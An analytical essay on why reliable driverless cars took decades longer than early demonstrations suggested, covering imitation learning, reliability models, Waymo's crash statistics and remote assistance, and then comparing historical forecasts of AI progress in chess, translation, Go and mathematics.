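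DAgger is awkward to use on public roads because a half-trained network has to drive and make mistakes, which is dangerous, and people have to label what it should have done each time. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reduces the danger by letting a network gather new data only after a mathematical check certifies that its steering would settle back towards the intended path. The test vehicle was a small model on an indoor track. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) says the labelling alone makes the method impractical for large-scale automated driving.

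Developers therefore do much of this work in simulation. An open-loop simulation replays the car's surroundings from a recorded drive, and other vehicles move as they did that day whatever the car does. In a closed-loop simulation, other vehicles react to the car, so its mistakes affect what happens next. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lets the simulated car drift off course and then trains it against the path the recorded driver took.

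Reinforcement learning does without an expert to imitate. The simulated car tries different actions and receives rewards or penalties under rules its developers wrote. The rules and the simulator are hard to get right. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation* calls such systems notoriously unstable to tune and notes that what they learn often carries over poorly to real roads. Developers still use recordings of people to train simulated road users to behave like them.

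### From ALVINN to the robotaxis

Engineers knew most of this long before driverless cars carried paying passengers. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University, a small neural network that learned from examples to steer a van using camera images. Pomerleau saw that a good driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to return to it. He shifted and rotated the recorded images so the van appeared to have strayed, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back.

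Networks that only react to the road ahead also have trouble at junctions. Two drivers with the same view of a crossroads may turn opposite ways because they are going to different places, and a network that learns only from the view cannot tell which driver to copy. Researchers later fixed this by also giving the network the intended route, a method called conditional imitation learning.

In 2018 Waymo's researchers described ChauffeurNet, a driving model that received a simplified map-like view from above instead of raw camera images. They trained it on 30 million examples of human driving and found that copying human drivers was still not enough. They improved it by altering the recorded paths, so that its training included situations such as drifting towards the edge of the road, and by adding penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The 30 million examples came to about 60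 days of non-stop driving, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how far the company has since moved away from copying human drivers. It used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but its cars' driverless miles now far outnumber the miles in those recordings. Waymo's engineers train the system with a simulator and a "critic", a separate model that looks for poor driving. When the critic flags something in a real journey, the engineers generate a better response, add it to the training data, and test the result in simulation before it goes into the cars.

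Eight months later, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) said that nothing substitutes for miles driven with no human in the car. The claim favors the company, which has more of those miles than its American rivals. But the theory of compounding error supports it, since recordings of human driving contain few of the situations that a machine gets itself into.

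Tesla bet that developers most needed more examples of human driving. By 2019, Miller reports, it had gathered more than a billion miles from customers' cars running its driver-assistance software, against about 10 million for Waymo. Its engineers looked for situations that the software handled badly, found similar ones across the fleet and retrained the network on them. If the bet was right, Tesla should have reached driverless service first. Seven years later it had driven a tiny fraction of Waymo's driverless distance. A hundredfold advantage in mileage was evidently not decisive, though the comparison is rough because the companies also use different sensors and maps, and Tesla wants cars that can drive almost anywhere.

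### What the recordings leave out

Ordinary driving fills most of any collection of recordings. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 10 million miles of data. Engineers use the term **long tail** for the many kinds of rare situation that together cause most remaining failures. More recording helps slowly, because there are very many of these situations and each is rare. Sridhar Lakshmanan, an engineer at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, said that the number of unusual cases to test keeps growing: "The edges just keep multiplying." He thought driverless cars already matched human decisions to an almost spooky degree in typical conditions.

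The recordings also show what drivers did but not why. A driver might have braked because of a red light, a pedestrian, or a half-remembered accident at the same corner. A network that responds to the wrong cause will score well as long as that cause and the real one occur together. Miller makes a related complaint about Tesla's system, which turns images into driving commands in one step, so engineers can't be sure why a car braked. Waymo keeps some intermediate results that people can inspect, such as the positions of objects, and separately checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

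Copying a human driver also copies the driver's faults. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even a perfect copy of imperfect demonstrations can perform poorly, because it reproduces what the person did instead of what they meant to do.

People handle strange situations on the road mostly with knowledge they gained outside the car. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane beside it. A system that checks only for free space would drive past, but a person knows the fire is dangerous and turns round. Similarly, when a police officer directs traffic by hand after a collision, the driver has to work out what the gestures mean at that scene. Novella doubted that software would need general AI (human-like intelligence across all subjects) to handle such situations.

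Waymo now gets some of this knowledge from a model it trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, which learned from text and images on a wide range of subjects. The model processes camera images and sends hints to the driving system, such as to take another route. The knowledge still comes from people, but from their writing and photographs rather than their driving, and it became available only with the large language models of the 2020s. Waymo finds such models too slow to control a car in real time and weak at judging space, so a faster system does the driving.

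## Why reliable driving took longer than demonstrations suggested

Engineers demonstrated self-driving cars decades before anyone could hail one. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy dated the first demonstrations to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon vehicle drove itself on roads. In 1995 Pomerleau and a colleague crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Karpathy remembers a perfect ride round Palo Alto in one of Google's cars around 2014, when he thought the technology was very close.

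Google's project later became Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dates Waymo's first public robotaxi service to 2020, in Phoenix. They wrote it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

### What a perfect ride shows

Google's test results from about the time of Karpathy's ride help explain the delay. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites the company's 2015 report to California, in which test drivers had to take over for safety 69 times in 424,331 miles. That is once every 6,150 miles, so a passenger on a ten-mile ride had only about a 1 in 600 chance of seeing a takeover.

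In Google's simulations, 13 of those 69 events ended with the car hitting something, or one every 33,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's first four cities have a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles, according to Teoh and colleagues' figures. Many of Google's 13 contacts might have been too minor to report, but the cars clearly still needed their test drivers, which a passenger could not have learned from a single ride.

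Karpathy attributes the gap to the harm that mistakes can do. If they do little harm, a company can sell a product soon after the first good demonstration, but a driving mistake can kill someone. Teoh and colleagues recall two crashes that were each enough to close a whole programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

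Google could not easily sell a car that still needed supervision. In 2013 it was testing a system that drove on highways while a person watched the road, and one of the testers fell asleep at about 55 mph. The company dropped the project and turned to cars that would need no supervision. People stop paying attention when they rarely have to intervene, so a nearly reliable car can be more dangerous than a plainly unreliable one.

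### Two models of the remaining work

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. Karpathy calls improving reliability a "march of nines" and says every nine takes the same amount of effort. He thinks his team added two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or roughly one every two years.

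In *Where's My Self-Driving Car?*, Novella asks readers to imagine a football field divided into ten stretches, the first ten yards long and each of the others twice as long as the one before. The tenth stretch is 5,120 yards long and the whole field is 10,230 yards. A player who has crossed nine stretches seems to be 90% of the way there but has covered slightly less than half the distance.

Suppose that five steps remain and the first takes a year:

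- If each step costs the same, the work takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 years.
- If each step costs twice the last, it takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years.

After two steps, the models' totals differ by only one year (two years versus three), so a forecaster watching early progress could hardly tell which model applied.

Progress appears to stall in both models. Even if each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% reliability takes the same effort, the share of successful drives rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09. The slowdown that Novella saw in 2021 is therefore not evidence that the work was getting harder.

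Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a third model. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, assumes that the failure rate falls as a power of the distance driven:

failure rate = α × (miles)^−β

Here α is the starting failure rate and β measures how fast the developers learn. If β is 0.5, cutting failures to a tenth takes 100 times as many miles. A fleet whose total mileage triples every year reaches that hundredfold increase in a little over four years, and each further nine takes the same time again. Karpathy's model can therefore hold when progress is measured in years, even though each nine takes far more miles than the last, provided mileage keeps growing at that rate.

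Perrone's illustrative numbers are much too pessimistic for Waymo. With β at 0.5, cars would need to drive four trillion miles, more than Americans drive in a year, to bring deaths down to one per 100 million miles. At Waymo's present mileage, the same numbers imply more than one death per million miles. By Waymo's count, its cars have had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. Perrone does count simulated miles, though, and Waymo has driven a great many.

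### One fix or a hundred

Whether each nine costs the same depends largely on how engineers deal with the long tail. Take an invented car with these faults:

| Kinds of fault | How often each occurs | Failures from all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 miles |
| 10 | once in 100,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 miles |
| 100 | once in 10 million miles | 1 in 100,000 miles |

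Fixing the most common fault gains about one nine of reliability. If engineers must fix each fault separately, the next nine takes ten fixes and the one after that a hundred, so the effort rises tenfold at each step, which is steeper than Novella's doubling. But if one improvement to the software's general understanding removes all ten faults at once, and a similar one removes the hundred, the effort may stay level. Waymo's use of a general-purpose AI model is partly a bet on such improvements.

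A large fleet at least finds rare cases quickly. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or under 900,000 miles per lifetime. Waymo's cars cover over four million miles a week, so they should encounter a once-in-a-lifetime situation at least four times a week on average.

Driverless cars encounter new situations when they enter new cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep running into events for which they have no script. Some of the problems occur in ordinary situations. Skeptic describes Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, which American law forbids because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled the software, but Austin officials reported more incidents after an earlier update. In 2026 the company also recalled 3,871 vehicles after some of them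 entered closed construction zones on freeways. A software fix reaches every car in the fleet, but the Austin cases suggest that it may not work the first time.

### Which model fits the record

Crash rates fit neither model well. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to police fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. At that pace, a nine (a tenfold improvement) would take about six years. However, they judged the Waymo car to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. Better software can prevent some crashes that other drivers' mistakes would cause, but the rate cannot easily fall tenfold while other drivers keep hitting Waymo's cars.

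A better measure would be how often the software makes a serious mistake of its own, but companies do not regularly publish that figure, so it can only be estimated roughly. Google's 13 likely contacts in 2015 come to 31 per million miles. From 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues counted 372 incidents, many of them trivial, in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Across all the companies they studied, the automated car was the likely or possible main cause in about a tenth of incidents. If that share holds for Waymo, its cars had about 0.8 such incidents per million miles.

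That is a fortyfold improvement, or about 1.6 nines, in eight or nine years. The estimate compares simulated contacts with real ones. It also gives only an average pace, so it cannot show whether each nine took longer than the last.

The dates slightly favour Karpathy's model. Twenty-eight years passed between the 1986 demonstration and his ride, and only six between the ride and a public service. If each stage took twice as long as the one before, the second would have been longer. But both models describe effort, which may not match elapsed time, and developers spent far more after 2014. Karpathy told Patel that driverless cars were "nowhere near done", because more nines remained and he was waiting for a time when people no longer needed driving licences.

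### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A developer also has to show that the car is reliable, which is slow because road deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate reliability.

Let *r* be the number of deaths per mile among human drivers, and suppose that a driverless car is exactly as dangerous. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the car is safer, a tester needs a distance at which a car no safer than people would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

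- e^(−*rn*) = 0.05
- *rn* = 3.0
- *n* = 3 ÷ *r*

Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, about 650 times the distance in Google's 2015 report. At the 2024 American rate of 1.19, which Skeptic gives, they would have to drive 252 million.

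Measuring the death rate accurately takes much longer. The random error in a count is about its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 42 years at Waymo's present pace.

Kalra and Paddock's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They correctly thought it impossible to cover the distances needed to show that the cars were safe before releasing them to the public. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, but it did so by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after the service had opened.

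The company still does not report deaths separately, because it says it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. The 275 million figure also applies only if nobody dies, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a safety comparison that includes them takes fewer miles. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. At that rate, about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that driverless cars have fewer of them.

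### Waymo's crashes and people's

The table shows two comparisons, with rates in crashes per million miles. Waymo's own comparison covers five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The independent one, by Teoh and colleagues, covers about 50 million miles in four cities up to the end of 2024.

| Study | Type of crash | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
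| Waymo | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

Both studies count crashes regardless of fault and leave out freeways. Waymo has to report minor scrapes that human drivers would never mention. It therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. It also gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and made what they admit is a subjective judgement about whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered no for 78% of the 736 incidents they examined across all companies.

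Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the wider urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in the city by the company's figures and about 76% fewer by those of Teoh and colleagues. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%, though Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low figure. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

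The advantage also depends on the type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle in front, though other drivers still hit them from behind fairly often.

Waymo's most impressive safety figure is based on the fewest crashes. The company reported 92% fewer serious crashes at about 170 million miles, then 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. The latest figure reflects about three crashes where 58 were expected. That gap is far too large to be luck, but one or two more crashes would erase the apparent improvement since the earlier figures.

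### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars are often empty, and Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes. Having fewer people to injure makes the injury figures look better, but airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the airbag figures improved by about as much. Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Skeptic cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Waymo says the reduction was still 90% compared with people driving recent models.

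Streetsblog USA objects that human drivers set far too low a bar, because a car that beats the average driver may still drive worse than a careful one. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The objection is sound, but it concerns how safe the cars should be and does not weaken the evidence that replacing average drivers with these cars would prevent injuries.

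Schneier on Security quotes an author of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence*, who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths as tests of automated vehicles have. But doctors running a drug trial check whether treated patients do worse than a control group. For automated vehicles, the control group is human drivers, and they are doing worse than Waymo's cars. The argument is stronger against developers who publish no mileage, since outsiders cannot work out their crash rates.

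Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A car that blocks a fire engine may hurt someone without crashing. Nobody has a good benchmark for how often human drivers cause such events, so it is hard to say how far they offset the safety gains.

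### Help from a distance

When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a situation, it can request advice from a person in a remote centre. Karpathy suspects companies have moved the human out of sight instead of removing them, though he says he does not know the details of Waymo's system.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistance staff do not watch the cars continuously. They answer questions the cars send, and the cars can reject their advice. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only a special American team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

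In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time and was providing over 400,000 rides a week. Their shifts add up to about 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so they cannot be driving the cars. They could still be helping often, though, since that is enough time for ten answers of about ten seconds each.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars, according to the office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, which the car was free to reject. Tesla told the office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

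SAE International's scale allows remote advice but not remote steering, so Waymo's service counts as driverless, but a Tesla does not when someone is steering it remotely. Where cars receive remote help, the crash figures cover the software and its helpers together. The need for that help also shows that the software still gets stuck, although it now usually recognises this and stops safely.

### Choosing the roads

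Waymo also made its task easier by choosing where to drive. The cars in its safety data travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo says that none of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow.

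Novella guessed in 2021 that driverless cars might start on highways and leave chaotic city streets for last. Waymo did the reverse, and still has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Highways are simpler to drive on, but a mistake at 65 mph is much more likely to kill someone, so a company still finding rare faults in its cars has good reason to begin on slow streets.

These limits are part of the definition of Level 4, so the service is still driverless, but they are a reason not to treat it as proof that Level 5 is close. They also limit what can be predicted from the crash figures, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo enters later. Atlanta, which was not in their study, provides a small test. Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 8.6 million miles there, slightly better than its average elsewhere.

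## Forecasts for other tasks that people already perform

If a machine is easier to forecast when there is a human performer to copy, that should be true of tasks other than driving. People played chess, translated Russian and took dictation long before anyone built machines to do so. Computer scientists predicted when machines would perform several such tasks, and enough time has passed to check their predictions.

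### Chess and theorems

In a 1957 speech, printed the next year, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

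The chess forecast came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997. Its slip ratio is therefore 4, slightly worse than the 3.5 or so that Bhabha's fusion forecast would have if a power station started up today.

The ratio for the theorem forecast depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. Counting that proof gives a ratio of 3.9, and a stricter standard would give a higher one.

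When Simon and Newell made their forecast, they had already helped to write a program that found proofs, and they knew of others that played fair checkers or had learned the rudiments of chess. Chess also had all the advantages of a task people already perform, including centuries of recorded games and a clear standard to beat. Deep Blue made some use of grandmasters' knowledge, but it won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no person does.

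Simon went further in 1960, forecasting that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this alongside similar forecasts by Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky. Such quotations may give an unbalanced picture of the field. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the early hype came from a few prominent voices, and Shannon was among the more cautious. Shannon's 1961 forecast of something close to a science-fiction robot in 10 or 15 years is hard to reconcile with that description of him, but a survey supports the broader point that the hype came from a few people. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most put human-level AI more than 40 years away.

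### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed them in, and the translations came out almost at once. The Georgetown linguist Léon Dostert forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

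Few people knew more about human translation than Dostert, who had been Eisenhower's interpreter and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a Russian-to-English translation program with 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings) and six rules. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, and a rule chose between them by checking a neighbouring word or ending. The stem *ugl-*, for example, became "angle" before one ending and "coal" before another.

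There were a little over 60 sentences, mostly about chemistry. None was a question or contained a negative, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. About 20 covered other subjects. Journalists liked these best, but the linguists had written dictionary codes specially to make them work.

The English read so well because of these restrictions. Observers assumed that a bigger dictionary would produce more translations of the same quality, and newspapers reported that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the demonstration's coding for a few months and then abandoned that coding. Ten years later ALPAC, a committee set up by the project's funders, complained that machine translations still needed extensive editing by people. By then 12 years had passed since the five-year forecast, so its slip ratio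 was at least 2.4.

A generous judge might say that machines reached Dostert's "important" fields by the early 1980s, when a Canadian system was translating weather bulletins every day. General translation good enough for everyday use came decades later. People had been translating texts for centuries, but the programmers of 1954 had no method for learning from these translations. IBM researchers found one around 1990, using the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. The translations were therefore little help to developers for more than 30 years.

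### Vision and speech

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposes that summer workers at MIT build "a significant part of a visual system", which Papert hoped would be a landmark in pattern recognition. A popular story exaggerates this goal, claiming that MIT researchers expected a few students to solve computer vision in the summer of 1966. *50 years of computer vision*, a mailing-list post, reports that Minsky later told a class the goal had been a specific early project, and that an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, was in charge of it.

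The memo set no date for computer vision as a whole, so it has no slip ratio. It does show that the laboratory's researchers had little idea how much work seeing involves, even though they could see. Programs that could label everyday photographs about as well as people arrived only in the 2010s.

One forecast about speech recognition came true on time. In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and under 10% error. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976. But the speaker had to keep to one narrow subject and a fixed grammar, and the computer took far longer to process a sentence than the speaker took to say it. Microsoft did not report matching professional transcribers on ordinary telephone conversation until 2016.

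Harpy's developers met their goal on schedule partly because their funders had specified a task small enough to plan. A forecast for robotaxis in one city and a specified set of weather conditions has the same advantage over a forecast for robotaxis everywhere.

### Go and mathematics

More recent forecasts have often been too pessimistic instead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned by imitating recorded human games, but a successor that learned entirely by playing against itself beat it easily.

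Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict a range of events. Some were experts in relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and questions on three written tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

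The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

Machines did better than forecast at tests that people already take and worse at industrial processes that no person performs, which is good evidence for critics of the fusion comparison. However, the two groups also differ in how easily they can be copied. An AI company can copy a program at almost no cost, whereas engineers have to build each hydrogen plant. Driving belongs partly in both groups, since its software is easy to copy but its cars, depots and permits are not.

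*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that machine-learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could write one.

The largest surprise concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. For 2030 the median was 20.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

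On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The panel's question will stay formally open for at least two years, because it depends on the Clay Institute accepting the proof.

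The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came early, even though nobody had proved it before and there was no human performance to copy. At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. The superforecaster Dan Mayland wondered whether to dismiss the remark as hype. A different company's model helped to solve one after about 22 months, so Hassabis's date was much closer than the panel's.

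Forecasters do better over short periods when they can extrapolate from a recent score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the predictions of 421 people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But they were 20 points too low on a computer-security test, and they expected three AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

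The table gives slip ratios for the forecasts that named a date.

| Task | Forecast made | Expected | Achieved | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in important fields | 1954 | 1957–59 | Not by 1966 | At least 2.4 |
| Chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
| Important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996, on a generous reading | 3.9 |
| Any work a person can do | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet | At least 3.3 |
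| Understanding speech, 1,000 words | 1971 | 1976 | 1976 | 1 |
| Beating the best Go players | 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 | At most 0.19 |
| Beating the best Go players | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | 0.2 |

People already performed every task in the table, so that cannot explain why some forecasts were four times too short and others five times too long. Computing power and methods of learning from data had improved enormously by the 2010s, yet forecasts for driving in that decade were too optimistic. A Go program can lose millions of practice games without doing harm, and the rules of Go never change. People remember forecasts that missed badly, so the table probably makes forecasters look worse than they usually are.

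### Why "easy for people" is a poor guide

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults in intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Christiano applied this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to driving. It undermines an inference that the critics' case can encourage, that a computer should soon be able to drive because almost any adult can learn to.

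Moravec gave the same evolutionary explanation as Christiano, that perception and movement have been evolving for about a billion years and deliberate reasoning for far less time. We do the older tasks so well, without noticing any effort, that we underestimate how much computation they take. Mitchell counts this among the errors that keep making AI researchers overconfident. She cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. That would include noticing that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

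The robotics company Physical Intelligence notes that computers have long been able to plan routes through traffic, but that making a peanut butter sandwich is exceptionally hard for a robot. The roboticist Benjie Holson has proposed a "Robot Olympics" of such household chores, including putting a key in a lock and turning socks inside out.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he says a proper test would compare how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI. He thinks that simple rules about which tasks are easy for AI have caused both alarm and false comfort. Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) summarises his view that the paradox reveals more about technologists' values than about the facts.

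Some evidence supports him. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT could do it the following year. Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver five years before AI reached olympiad gold in mathematics, whereas Moravec's paradox would predict that machines master olympiad mathematics before city driving.

The critics' inference fails even if Narayanan is right, because it requires that tasks easy for people are usually easy for machines. If he is right that human difficulty is unrelated to machine difficulty, the ease of driving for people doesn't help predict when a computer will learn it. If Moravec is right, that ease suggests driving will be hard for computers.

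### Armstrong and Sotala's ninety-five predictions

Human-level AI has the most complete human counterpart of these tasks, since every person already has the intelligence it would need to match. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

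The predicted dates for AI often differed by 50 years or more. The most common prediction was that AI was about two decades away, whenever the forecaster was writing. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were similar to the rest. The researchers found little support for a rival theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

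Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that their data had no column for expertise. They instead used a column recording how each prediction was justified, so some people, including Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

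Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Among people working specifically on general, human-level AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The percentages are rough because each group made so few predictions, but they fit the pattern in which people committed to a project are the most hopeful about it.

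A count made in 2012 could include failures but no successes, because no forecast of human-level AI could yet have come true. The count is therefore good evidence that the early dates were wrong and that forecasters disagreed, but weak evidence about dates after 2012. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) instead examined several well-known predictions closely in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models were more reliable than expert judgement.

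### Lifts and trains without drivers

Automation has already replaced people in some kinds of transport. Push-button lifts that needed no attendant existed by about 1900, but operators remained common in large buildings for another half-century. Many passengers distrusted lifts without an operator. Manufacturers also had to work out how to send a whole bank of lifts to the right floors at rush hour, which is harder than running one lift, and they managed this only around 1950. By then, a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers had given landlords a strong reason to switch.

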